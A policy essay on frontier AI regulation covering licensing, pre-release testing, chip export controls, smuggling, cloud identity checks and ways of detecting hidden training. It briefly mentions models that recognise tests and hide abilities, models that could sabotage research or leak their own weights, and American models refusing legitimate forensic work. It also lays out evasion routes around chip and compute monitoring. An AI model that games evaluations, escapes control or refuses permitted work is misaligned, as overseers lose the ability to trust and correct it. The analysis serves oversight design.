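Refusing a licence before training prevents the most harm, because no dangerous model exists yet for anyone to steal. But officials would know the least at that stage, because they would be judging a plan, and abilities can appear unexpectedly during training. So officials should probably base a licence to train mainly on things they can check in advance, such as security, and assess abilities once there is a model to test.

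### What a delay costs

Suppose a rival is four months (about 120 days) behind the leading developer and is abroad, where the testing rule doesn't apply. If the government holds each of the leader's models before release, the delay uses up part of that lead. The last column assumes that 30 days of the government's testing overlap with the company's own.

| Hold before release | Share of a four-month lead | Share if 30 days overlap |
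|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 0% |
| 45 days | 38% | 13% |
| 90 days | 75% | 50% |

A 45-day hold therefore causes a long delay if officials start testing only when the company has finished the model, and a fairly short one if they start earlier. Starting earlier would require the company to share an unfinished model. The model might change before release, so officials would need a few days at the end to repeat the most important tests.

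These losses don't build up from one release to the next. The developer's researchers keep working during the hold, so they finish the next model on schedule and each release is only 45 days late. A hold before training is much worse because the delays can add up. If a developer trains three models in a row, waits 45 days for permission each time and has no other work for its computers, it falls 135 days behind and loses the whole lead. In practice it would apply early and use the computers for other work, but the risk is still large enough that a training licence should cover a company's plans for about a year rather than a single run.

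A 45-day hold on every small update would also cause problems. Companies change their models every few weeks, and customers would wait longer for a security fix than the company took to write it. A workable rule would require a new test only when a change made the model significantly more capable or weakened its safeguards.

Delay also has benefits not counted in this calculation. If officials share what they find with power companies and hospitals, those organisations can use the 45 days to repair their systems. Warner's July bill would set up a secure site where operators of critical infrastructure could test their own systems against a model before its release.

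### Mistakes in both directions

A government can mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous model or stop a safe one. If releasing a dangerous model would cost society $100 billion and stopping a safe one for a few weeks would cost $2 billion, officials should stop a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 2%. About 98% of the models that only just exceed this level will turn out to be safe, so even a regulator making excellent decisions would look wrong almost every time it stopped one of them.

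The power to order a stop is hard to use well because companies and customers notice the harm from a mistaken stop immediately, but nobody can observe a disaster that a stop prevented. After enough apparent false alarms, officials may become reluctant to act. They could also become too cautious, as critics of drug regulation have long argued happens when officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. It is hard to predict which tendency would dominate in AI regulation, and this might change after the first serious accident.

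Overly cautious restrictions can slow business and also weaken security, because they can hinder defenders as well as attackers. The August letter from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner reports that while OpenAI's models were breaking into a company's network, the company had to rely on a Chinese model for the forensic work because American models kept refusing to help. The five senators also warn that unpredictable restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models. They cite the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. This evidence is suggestive at best, since share prices move for many reasons.

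Supporters of mandatory rules reply that without them, companies would judge their own models. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and other campaign groups argued that the government should set the standards, and that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Roll Call reported that even the technology executives who signed the White House commitment that month accepted that its steps might eventually belong in law.

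### Large companies and licences

Licensing tends to favour established companies. They can afford the lawyers and testers, they often help to write the standards, and their former employees are the obvious people to run the agency. When Altman called for licences in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. Delays can harm start-ups more than fees do. A start-up with enough money for six months could go bankrupt during a nine-month review and appeal, while a company with other products would hardly be affected.

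A high threshold limits this problem, because a company that can afford 10^26 operations isn't very small. But the threshold will cover smaller companies if the price of computing keeps falling, and efficient frontier models already fall below it. A licensing law could also set shorter deadlines for a developer's first model, or approve the model automatically if officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval protects companies from a slow agency, but it could let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed.

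### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The assessment covers political content as well as ordinary safety, and the rules require the chatbots' output to uphold "core socialist values".

Democratic governments can misuse licences too, even without revoking any. In September 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, suggested that stations could face consequences for showing the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's programme within hours and brought it back the following week. An AI company awaiting approval for a model worth billions would be at least as vulnerable if an official disliked its chatbot's answers about the President.

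The 2024 Senate bill allowed officials to consider only five kinds of risk, which was a good safeguard against abuse. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send Congress each order and to report twice a year on the use of the power. An independent agency with members from both parties would give more protection than a department run by one cabinet member, though presidents have lately claimed more control over such agencies. These safeguards reduce the risk of abuse, but a company that expects to need the agency's goodwill next year may still give in rather than go to court.

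This risk exists even without a new law, since the government stopped Fable 5 without one. The choice is therefore partly between a power with written limits and older powers with few limits. This is a strong argument for the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. It is a weaker argument for licensing, because officials would have to review every frontier model, while an emergency power would affect only a few.

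### Whether an agency could do the job

Government testers have an advantage over companies because they can use secret information. Much of what a person would need to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so a company's staff can't lawfully write a thorough test of whether a model reveals it, but Energy Department scientists can. This makes testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge, as in the ATOMIC Act, one of the best cases for a government role. Intelligence agencies have a similar advantage in testing models' hacking ability, because they know which techniques foreign states use.

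The government is behind in other areas. Khan notes that there are no accepted measures yet for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and warns that Congress might displace state laws before federal officials have a replacement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model might behave well during 45 days of testing and differently afterwards. This is less of a problem for tests of what a model can do than for tests of what it tends to do, although a model could also hide its abilities.

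Funding is also a limit. The 2024 Senate bill would have authorised $50 million for its new office, about a third of the roughly $140 million it costs to rent chips for one training run of 10^26 operations. The bill would also have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete for experts.

An agency without enough experts ends up depending on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed after approval, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Official approval can even reduce safety if customers trust it and stop making their own checks. These problems seem a good reason to begin with mandatory access, which would give officials practice in testing models, and to add a veto on release for a particular danger once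 officials can measure it reliably.

### The limits of free speech law

In the US, a licensing law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and go to court promptly to stop a film from being shown.

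Whether such protections apply to AI depends on what the government restricts. They are perhaps most likely to cover publishing weights, because a federal appeals court has held that the First Amendment protects source code. The status of a chatbot's answers is less clear. In a 2025 lawsuit against the company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Training a model and using it inside a company look more like conduct than speech, although developers would probably argue otherwise.

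The government could reply that it is restricting a dangerous ability, not an opinion. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which supports the idea that some technical information is dangerous enough to restrain. But the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

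On these precedents, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be easier to defend than those in the 2024 bill, because they have time limits, the Secretary must justify them, and a court can review them. The 2024 bill gave officials 90 days, put no burden of proof on them and let the developer appeal only to the Secretary who oversaw the office, although a court might still have heard an ordinary challenge. Constitutional objections are strongest against restrictions on publishing open weights and weaker against restrictions on internal use, yet most testing proposals concentrate on release.

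### When the check comes too late

Suppose a developer finishes a model on January 1, uses it internally for five months and releases it on June 1. Under Warner's September bill, officials would have to get access by April 17, when the model would have been writing code inside the company for 106 days. Under the July bill, the deadline would be May 11. The model could attack someone else's network, sabotage the developer's research or leak its own weights before any official saw it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal use, so a rule that tested models just before release might not have prevented it.

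ARI and its allies want models examined before internal as well as external deployment. A long hold before internal deployment would slow research, and developers use many models internally that they never release, so a 45-day review of each would be far too burdensome.

A short review would be less of a burden if it applied only before a developer gave a model risky permissions, such as access to the internet. The developer would have to share its test results and let officials run a few tests, perhaps for a week. Officials could do longer tests later, before release. If they found something alarming during the short review, they could use an emergency order to keep the model isolated while the developer worked on it.

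## Controls on chips and cloud computing

Laws that require reporting, audits and testing work on developers that a government can find and punish. A developer abroad can ignore them, but it still needs chips, and most of the best chips depend on American technology. The US therefore restricts chip exports, mainly to limit how much computing power China has for training and running AI models.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

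The chips needed to train a frontier model are much harder to hide than its weights, which a thief can carry on a portable drive. Performing 10^26 operations in three months takes 30,000 chips, which fill 3,750 servers at eight chips per server. If each server weighs 130 kilograms and draws 10 kilowatts, they weigh about 490 tonnes in total and need 38 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three companies supply almost all their fast memory. A government with influence over these firms can restrict supply worldwide. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so a developer has to keep buying new ones. But Ansari warns that this concentration in chipmaking may be ending, which would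 weaken the controls that depend on it.

### From the factory to the cloud customer

The table traces a chip from its maker to a hypothetical laboratory in Beijing that wants to use chips it can't legally buy.

| Step | Who has the chip | What US law requires | How the laboratory could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC makes it for Nvidia | US rules also cover chips made abroad with US technology | Order its own design through a front company |
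| Sale | A server maker, then a reseller in Singapore | A licence to export to China or to a company with its headquarters there, and a duty not to ignore warning signs | Set up a shell company with no visible Chinese owner |
| Data centre | An operator in Malaysia | A licence to send the chip on to China | Buy the chip from the operator and ship it under a false label |
| Cloud service | The operator rents it out | Since November 2026, a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies | Rent through a shell company, or from several providers |

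Officials have the most information at the second step, when an exporter files paperwork. Export controls rest on the assumption that officials can also verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect when it is diverted through another country. Ansari points out that the controls give officials no way to do either.

### What China may buy

US rules rank chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

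Until January 2026 the Commerce Department generally refused to license chips as powerful as the H200 for China. It now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is under a set limit. An exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, have the chips independently tested in the US, and sell China no more than half as many as it sells to Americans. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on these chips as they pass through the US.

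| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | China, December 2026 | China, if the AI OVERWATCH Act passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, designed for China | 2,400 | Licence, case by case | Licence, after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence, case by case | Licence, after notice to Congress |
| B200, from the newer Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Licence normally refused | Banned for at least 18 months |

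The permitted sales could matter more than smuggling. If Americans bought 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could apply to sell 300,000 to China, enough for ten simultaneous training runs of 30,000 chips each.

### Three measures in the defence bill

Congress is close to writing the strictest of these limits into law. In July 2026 the Senate added three bills on chips to its version of the annual defence bill. The House version lacked them, but the text that negotiators from both chambers released on December 8 includes all three, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass that text. A year earlier, the Senate passed another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, but the final defence bill did not include it, MeriTalk reported.

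The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the export of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale wouldn't reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, includes a rule meant to prevent evasion. Nvidia had responded to earlier controls by designing new chips, including the H20, that fell just below the limits. Under the April text, a chip is "restricted" if it scores above 21,000, or if it is a data-centre chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 and scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore keep seeking licences for the H200 but couldn't design a new chip for China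 that scored 20,900.

The April text would also cancel existing licences and give Congress 30 days' notice before each new one. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the proposal as a veto over sales of the H200 and AMD's rival MI325X. This power would be limited, because Congress can block an executive decision only by passing a measure that the President may reject.

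The MATCH Act aims to stop China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. It would also press allied countries to stop servicing equipment already in Chinese factories. The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to check whether exported chips have been diverted.

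### How many chips are smuggled

Every estimate of chip smuggling is uncertain because little of the trade has been observed. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on scattered public evidence, including press investigations of sellers. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That figure covers only sales the reporters could trace, so the true total was probably higher.

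Prosecutions give firmer evidence about a few networks. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers at US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025, and that the group set out dummy servers to fool inspectors. At an assumed $400,000 for each eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, a third of the number needed for a training run of 10^26 operations.

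Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

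Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. But under US export rules, a seller can "know" about a diversion if it is aware that one is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as evidence of that awareness. Even if Huang's belief was sincere, it wouldn't settle whether Nvidia had ignored warnings.

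Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, as well as a board committee on export controls. Huang also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. That is fair, since Nvidia can't search a warehouse in Malaysia, but it does decide which resellers it supplies. The committee has asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to appear on December 17 and has authorised a subpoena if he refuses, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

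### Identity checks for cloud customers

A laboratory can rent chips through the cloud instead of smuggling them. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. For large customers, Ansari describes checks that also cover the customer's ultimate owners, key staff, and intended use of the computing.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because of concern about hackers renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order told the department to also make the companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule covering both duties in January 2024, but hadn't finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The 2021 order is still in effect,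 but cloud companies have no duty under it until the department issues a final rule.

Policy has since concentrated on Chinese users. Besides the November rule on data centres, the January 2026 rule on H200s requires buyers to show that they can keep out unauthorised remote users. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said that adversaries shouldn't be "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A voluntary scheme may help companies that want to report misuse but fear being sued, though it would do little about providers that prefer not to look for it.

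A rule on large training runs could rely on billing records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours and send warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a warning at 10% would come after about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Students, hobbyists and nearly all small businesses would never reach that figure.

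Customers can evade such a count by dividing their work among providers. If a laboratory splits a run equally among 20 providers, each sees only 5% of it and none sends a warning. Splitting one training run across sites is technically difficult, but a laboratory could easily divide thousands of small experiments or the work of running a finished model. A central office could detect this by adding up reports from all the providers, but only if it could tell that 20 shell companies had the same owner.

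The reporting threshold also has to match the size of real clusters. According to Ansari, the 2023 order's reporting duties applied to clusters with a fast internal network and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A leading chip of the time could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual training precision, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. A cluster of 30,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, would have gone unreported. The order's separate duty to report training runs would have covered that run only if the company had disclosed it.

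Privacy is a reasonable objection to these rules, and its strength depends on what providers must record. Providers already keep billing records, and checking the identity of a customer who spends millions of dollars reveals little that a bank wouldn't know. Inspecting what people ask a model would be far more intrusive, and *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring each use of a model raises a sharper privacy problem than monitoring training runs. A rule limited to very large customers avoids most of these privacy problems, but it would miss a thief who needs only a few servers to run a stolen model.

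An American rule might also drive customers to foreign providers, which don't have to obey it. The US has some influence over providers that buy American chips, because it can make customer checks a condition of an export licence, but this doesn't work on a Chinese cloud company that uses Chinese chips.

### Using signal delays to locate a chip

Location verification is meant to show whether an exported chip is still roughly where its buyer promised to keep it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server times the exchange. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip's key produced it.

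No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. A chip in southern Malaysia could easily pass this test.

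A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply may be in southern China, or in Malaysia on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Proving which side of a border a chip is on requires a server close to the data centre and a reply within a fraction of a millisecond.

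A fast reply doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what for. A laboratory in Beijing could rent a chip in Malaysia that passed every location check, so location verification can't replace identity checks for cloud customers. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also put it in another device near the server and reply from there while the real chip was used in China. That would take considerable skill for each chip, so it is a bigger worry for a few valuable chips than for 10,000.

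A smuggler's easiest response is to disconnect the chip so that it never responds. Officials would then know that it was missing but not where it was. Chips that haven't been smuggled also go offline. If repairs stop 1% of a million exported chips from responding on a given day, officials get 10,000 false alarms. If they investigate only chips that fail to respond three days in a row, and the failures are independent, they would expect one false alarm. Failures aren't independent, since a power cut can disconnect a whole data centre, but officials could check one building more easily than thousands of scattered chips.

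Congress has softened its plans for location checks on exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required them within 180 days. A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year and a choice of methods, including periodic inspections and signal checks. The department could also record each exported chip's location and user, and could waive the rule if it overburdened American companies.

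If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, inspections are the weaker option, because inspectors may count dummy hardware as real. A check that requires each chip to sign a random number with its own key would expose the dummies. Huizenga's version also exempts chips inside the US, yet Hsu's network relabelled its chips in American warehouses. If smugglers buy chips in the US and lie at the border, requiring exporters to add a tracking function won't affect them. Nvidia could close this gap by including the function in every chip it sells.

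Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate helps to detect and prevent smuggling. But when Nvidia announced such software in December 2025, it was optional, and smugglers would presumably choose not to install it.

### New functions and new flaws

Nvidia has campaigned against mandatory chip functions under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out a kill switch. Huizenga's version states that it does not direct the department to require functions that hinder a chip's operation or meaningfully weaken its security, or to demand physical hardware changes for location checks.

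The reply addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but other security problems remain. Any added function gives attackers more code to search for flaws, and a flaw in a chip's firmware could affect millions of machines. A list of every exported chip and its user would also be very useful to spies. These risks seem manageable if the function can only sign a message and outside researchers can inspect the code.

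Buyers may distrust the function even if it is safe. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, partly because American legislators had proposed to track chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Customers in India or Brazil might have similar doubts about chips that report to a foreign government, and could buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

### Lost sales and Chinese chipmaking

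Controls can be expensive for American companies. When the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for chips it had made and could no longer sell. Lost sales also reduce the revenue Nvidia uses to develop new chips. But the loss is smaller when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because chips that don't go to China go to other customers. That is why the January rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act both include a test of whether Americans have enough supply.

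The strongest argument for selling American chips to China is that refusing could strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Techkoll reports that Huang told the Senate China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, which can spend the income on better chips and software. After some years, China might no longer need any technology that the US could withhold.

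Supporters of controls reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. It made this a national goal long before the first controls, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even though they were allowed to. Chinese factories also struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign equipment. Controls on chips alone give Huawei a protected market, but controls on equipment limit how many chips it can supply. The MATCH Act is therefore an important complement to the other two measures, but it relies on ASML and other foreign firms, whose governments may resent American pressure. Beijing has denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

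The disagreement is largely about timing. Refusing to sell chips to China reduces its computing power immediately but may make it more independent in five or ten years. If the most important advances in AI come within two or three years, the immediate effect matters more. If they take 15 years, helping a rival industry to grow could be a serious mistake. Different expectations about the pace of AI progress may explain why people who agree about the facts of the chip market still disagree about exports.

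### Running a stolen model takes few chips

Chip controls offer little protection once someone has stolen a model. Weights of 2 terabytes fit in the memory of 15 H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, so two servers with eight chips each would be enough to run the model. A compressed copy a quarter of that size would fit on four chips. Training the same model might have taken 30,000 chips. Even if controls made it impossible for a criminal group to gather that many, the group could still be able to rent or smuggle 16.

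The number of chips a thief has does limit how much they can do with the model. Suppose the model uses 400 billion weights for each token, which takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, and each chip sustains 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen chips would then produce 2,000 tokens a second, enough to run 40 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, which could act as a dangerous team of hackers. Running 10,000 copies, for instance to automate a large research programme, would take 4,000 chips. Models that reason for longer before they answer need more computing for each task.

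Chip controls restrict a thief who wants to use a stolen model to replace a whole research laboratory much more than one who wants to use it to attack a hospital. They would barely slow a government that already had hundreds of thousands of chips, since it could move 4,000 of them from other work on the day it obtained the weights.

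## Finding training that nobody has declared

Officials can question a developer about a training run only if they know that the run exists. If the developer hides it, officials have to find it through the chips it uses, the power it draws, the payments behind it or the people who work on it. Their chances of finding it depend mostly on the size of the run.

### How large a hidden run would be

A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts of power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, include more of the supporting equipment and estimate about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.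 By these estimates, the run needs 29 to 43 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use.

| Operations in 100 days | H100 chips | Power | What an observer outside might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 to 43 megawatts | Rows of large cooling towers |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 to 4 megawatts | Rooftop cooling units like a hospital's |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 to 0.4 megawatts | A few shipping containers |
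| 5.5 × 10^22 | 16 | About 0.02 megawatts | Nothing |

Sixteen chips fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. They are easy to hide, but they would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations.

### Chip registries and cloud records

A registry would give each advanced chip a number and record its owner and location from the factory until someone destroys it. Ansari thinks governments could set one up fairly soon. New chips would be easier to register because so few factories make them. For chips already sold, officials would have to rely on sales records and on owners who come forward.

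Watching the best-known AI companies would not be enough. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. *How to Catch a GPU* analyses Epoch AI's records, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only about 15% of them.

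Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Software trained on similar data from an MIT supercomputer recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work. Billing records and identity checks on cloud customers also miss any developer that owns its machines.

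### Satellite images and power use

Analysts who search satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plants. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is suspicious. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed every smaller one.

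Ten thousand chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. According to Kaplan, many of Anthropic's 2026 models took considerably fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A developer might therefore be able to train a model close to the frontier at a site that this classifier would miss. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 4,800 next year, 800 the year after and 130 in the third year.

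Electricity companies can look for undeclared training among customers that draw a large, steady load. A threshold of 10 megawatts would pick out at least several hundred data centres worldwide, along with cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Lowering it to 0.1 megawatts would add millions of ordinary businesses. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly identify other work as AI training. A developer that generates its own electricity may also be missing from the companies' records.

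Combining the two methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. But a determined state could hide a site underground or inside a factory. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can't rule out an actively concealed site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The paper relies on public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

### Inspectors and informants

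Inspectors can enter a suspicious building and examine the machines without any new technology. But there will never be enough inspectors to search every warehouse, so they need a reason to choose one. A chip that fails a location check or a tip from an informant might give them that reason.

Large training runs need many people to keep the hardware running. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians have to clean cables and reseat connectors by hand. Teague and colleagues consider a secret underwater data centre less likely than one underground or disguised as another industry, mainly because repairs would be extremely difficult. Laying the power cable would also require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, which others can track. A hidden site on land would still need electricians, technicians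 and engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Domestic whistleblower law protects people only where courts will enforce it, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Small projects have fewer possible informants, and a state can threaten or isolate those who work for it.

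### Monitoring built into hardware

Sensors and meters can help inspectors check what known chips are doing. They make it harder to hide forbidden training at a declared site, but they can't reveal a secret one.

The best recent test is in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which measured the current flowing into an AI chip with an external coil. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the chip sitting idle, training models and running finished ones. He fitted a detector to the recordings of idling and of running finished models, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

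The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 29,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. A more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model during the initial recording. The detector can then learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, so they would still need access to the site.

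A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. H100s already have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure meter. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

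Another approach, from cryptography, is a "proof of training", in which the developer regularly saves copies of the weights during a run and a checker repeats randomly chosen stretches to confirm that each copy leads to the next. This can show that a declared run took place as described, but not that the developer did no other training.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for proving which finished model is running. A company commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If that figure means extra computing, proving a random one in 1,000 answers would add about 7 to 10% to total computing, which a company might accept. But the proofs would reveal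 nothing about chips that the company left out of the scheme.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also proposes that companies account for all their computing, by logging every job and publishing how much computing went to research and how much to customers. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error in the accounts to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, that would be 60,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days.

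The table gives Ansari's ratings of the main methods.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections, software that recognises training when the customer cooperates |
| Near-term | Chip registries, location checks by software, recognition of disguised training |
| Needs research | Secure meters on chips, proofs of training, tamper-proof processors that monitor AI chips |
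| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

Most of the methods that would give treaty partners the strongest assurance are in the last two rows. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 methods for overseeing models already in use rely on commercial technology, which makes this kind of oversight appear more advanced. But the paper rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

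### Declared totals that mislead

A developer can also declare its training but mislead officials about the total computation, for example by splitting a run among cloud providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

Spreading one training run across distant sites is harder, but newer methods need the sites to exchange updates much less often. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion parameters, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, over ordinary internet connections. Training it on about 1 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Researchers don't yet know whether such methods can train frontier models. If they can, a developer could replace one conspicuous site with many ordinary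 ones, although it would need more staff and buildings.

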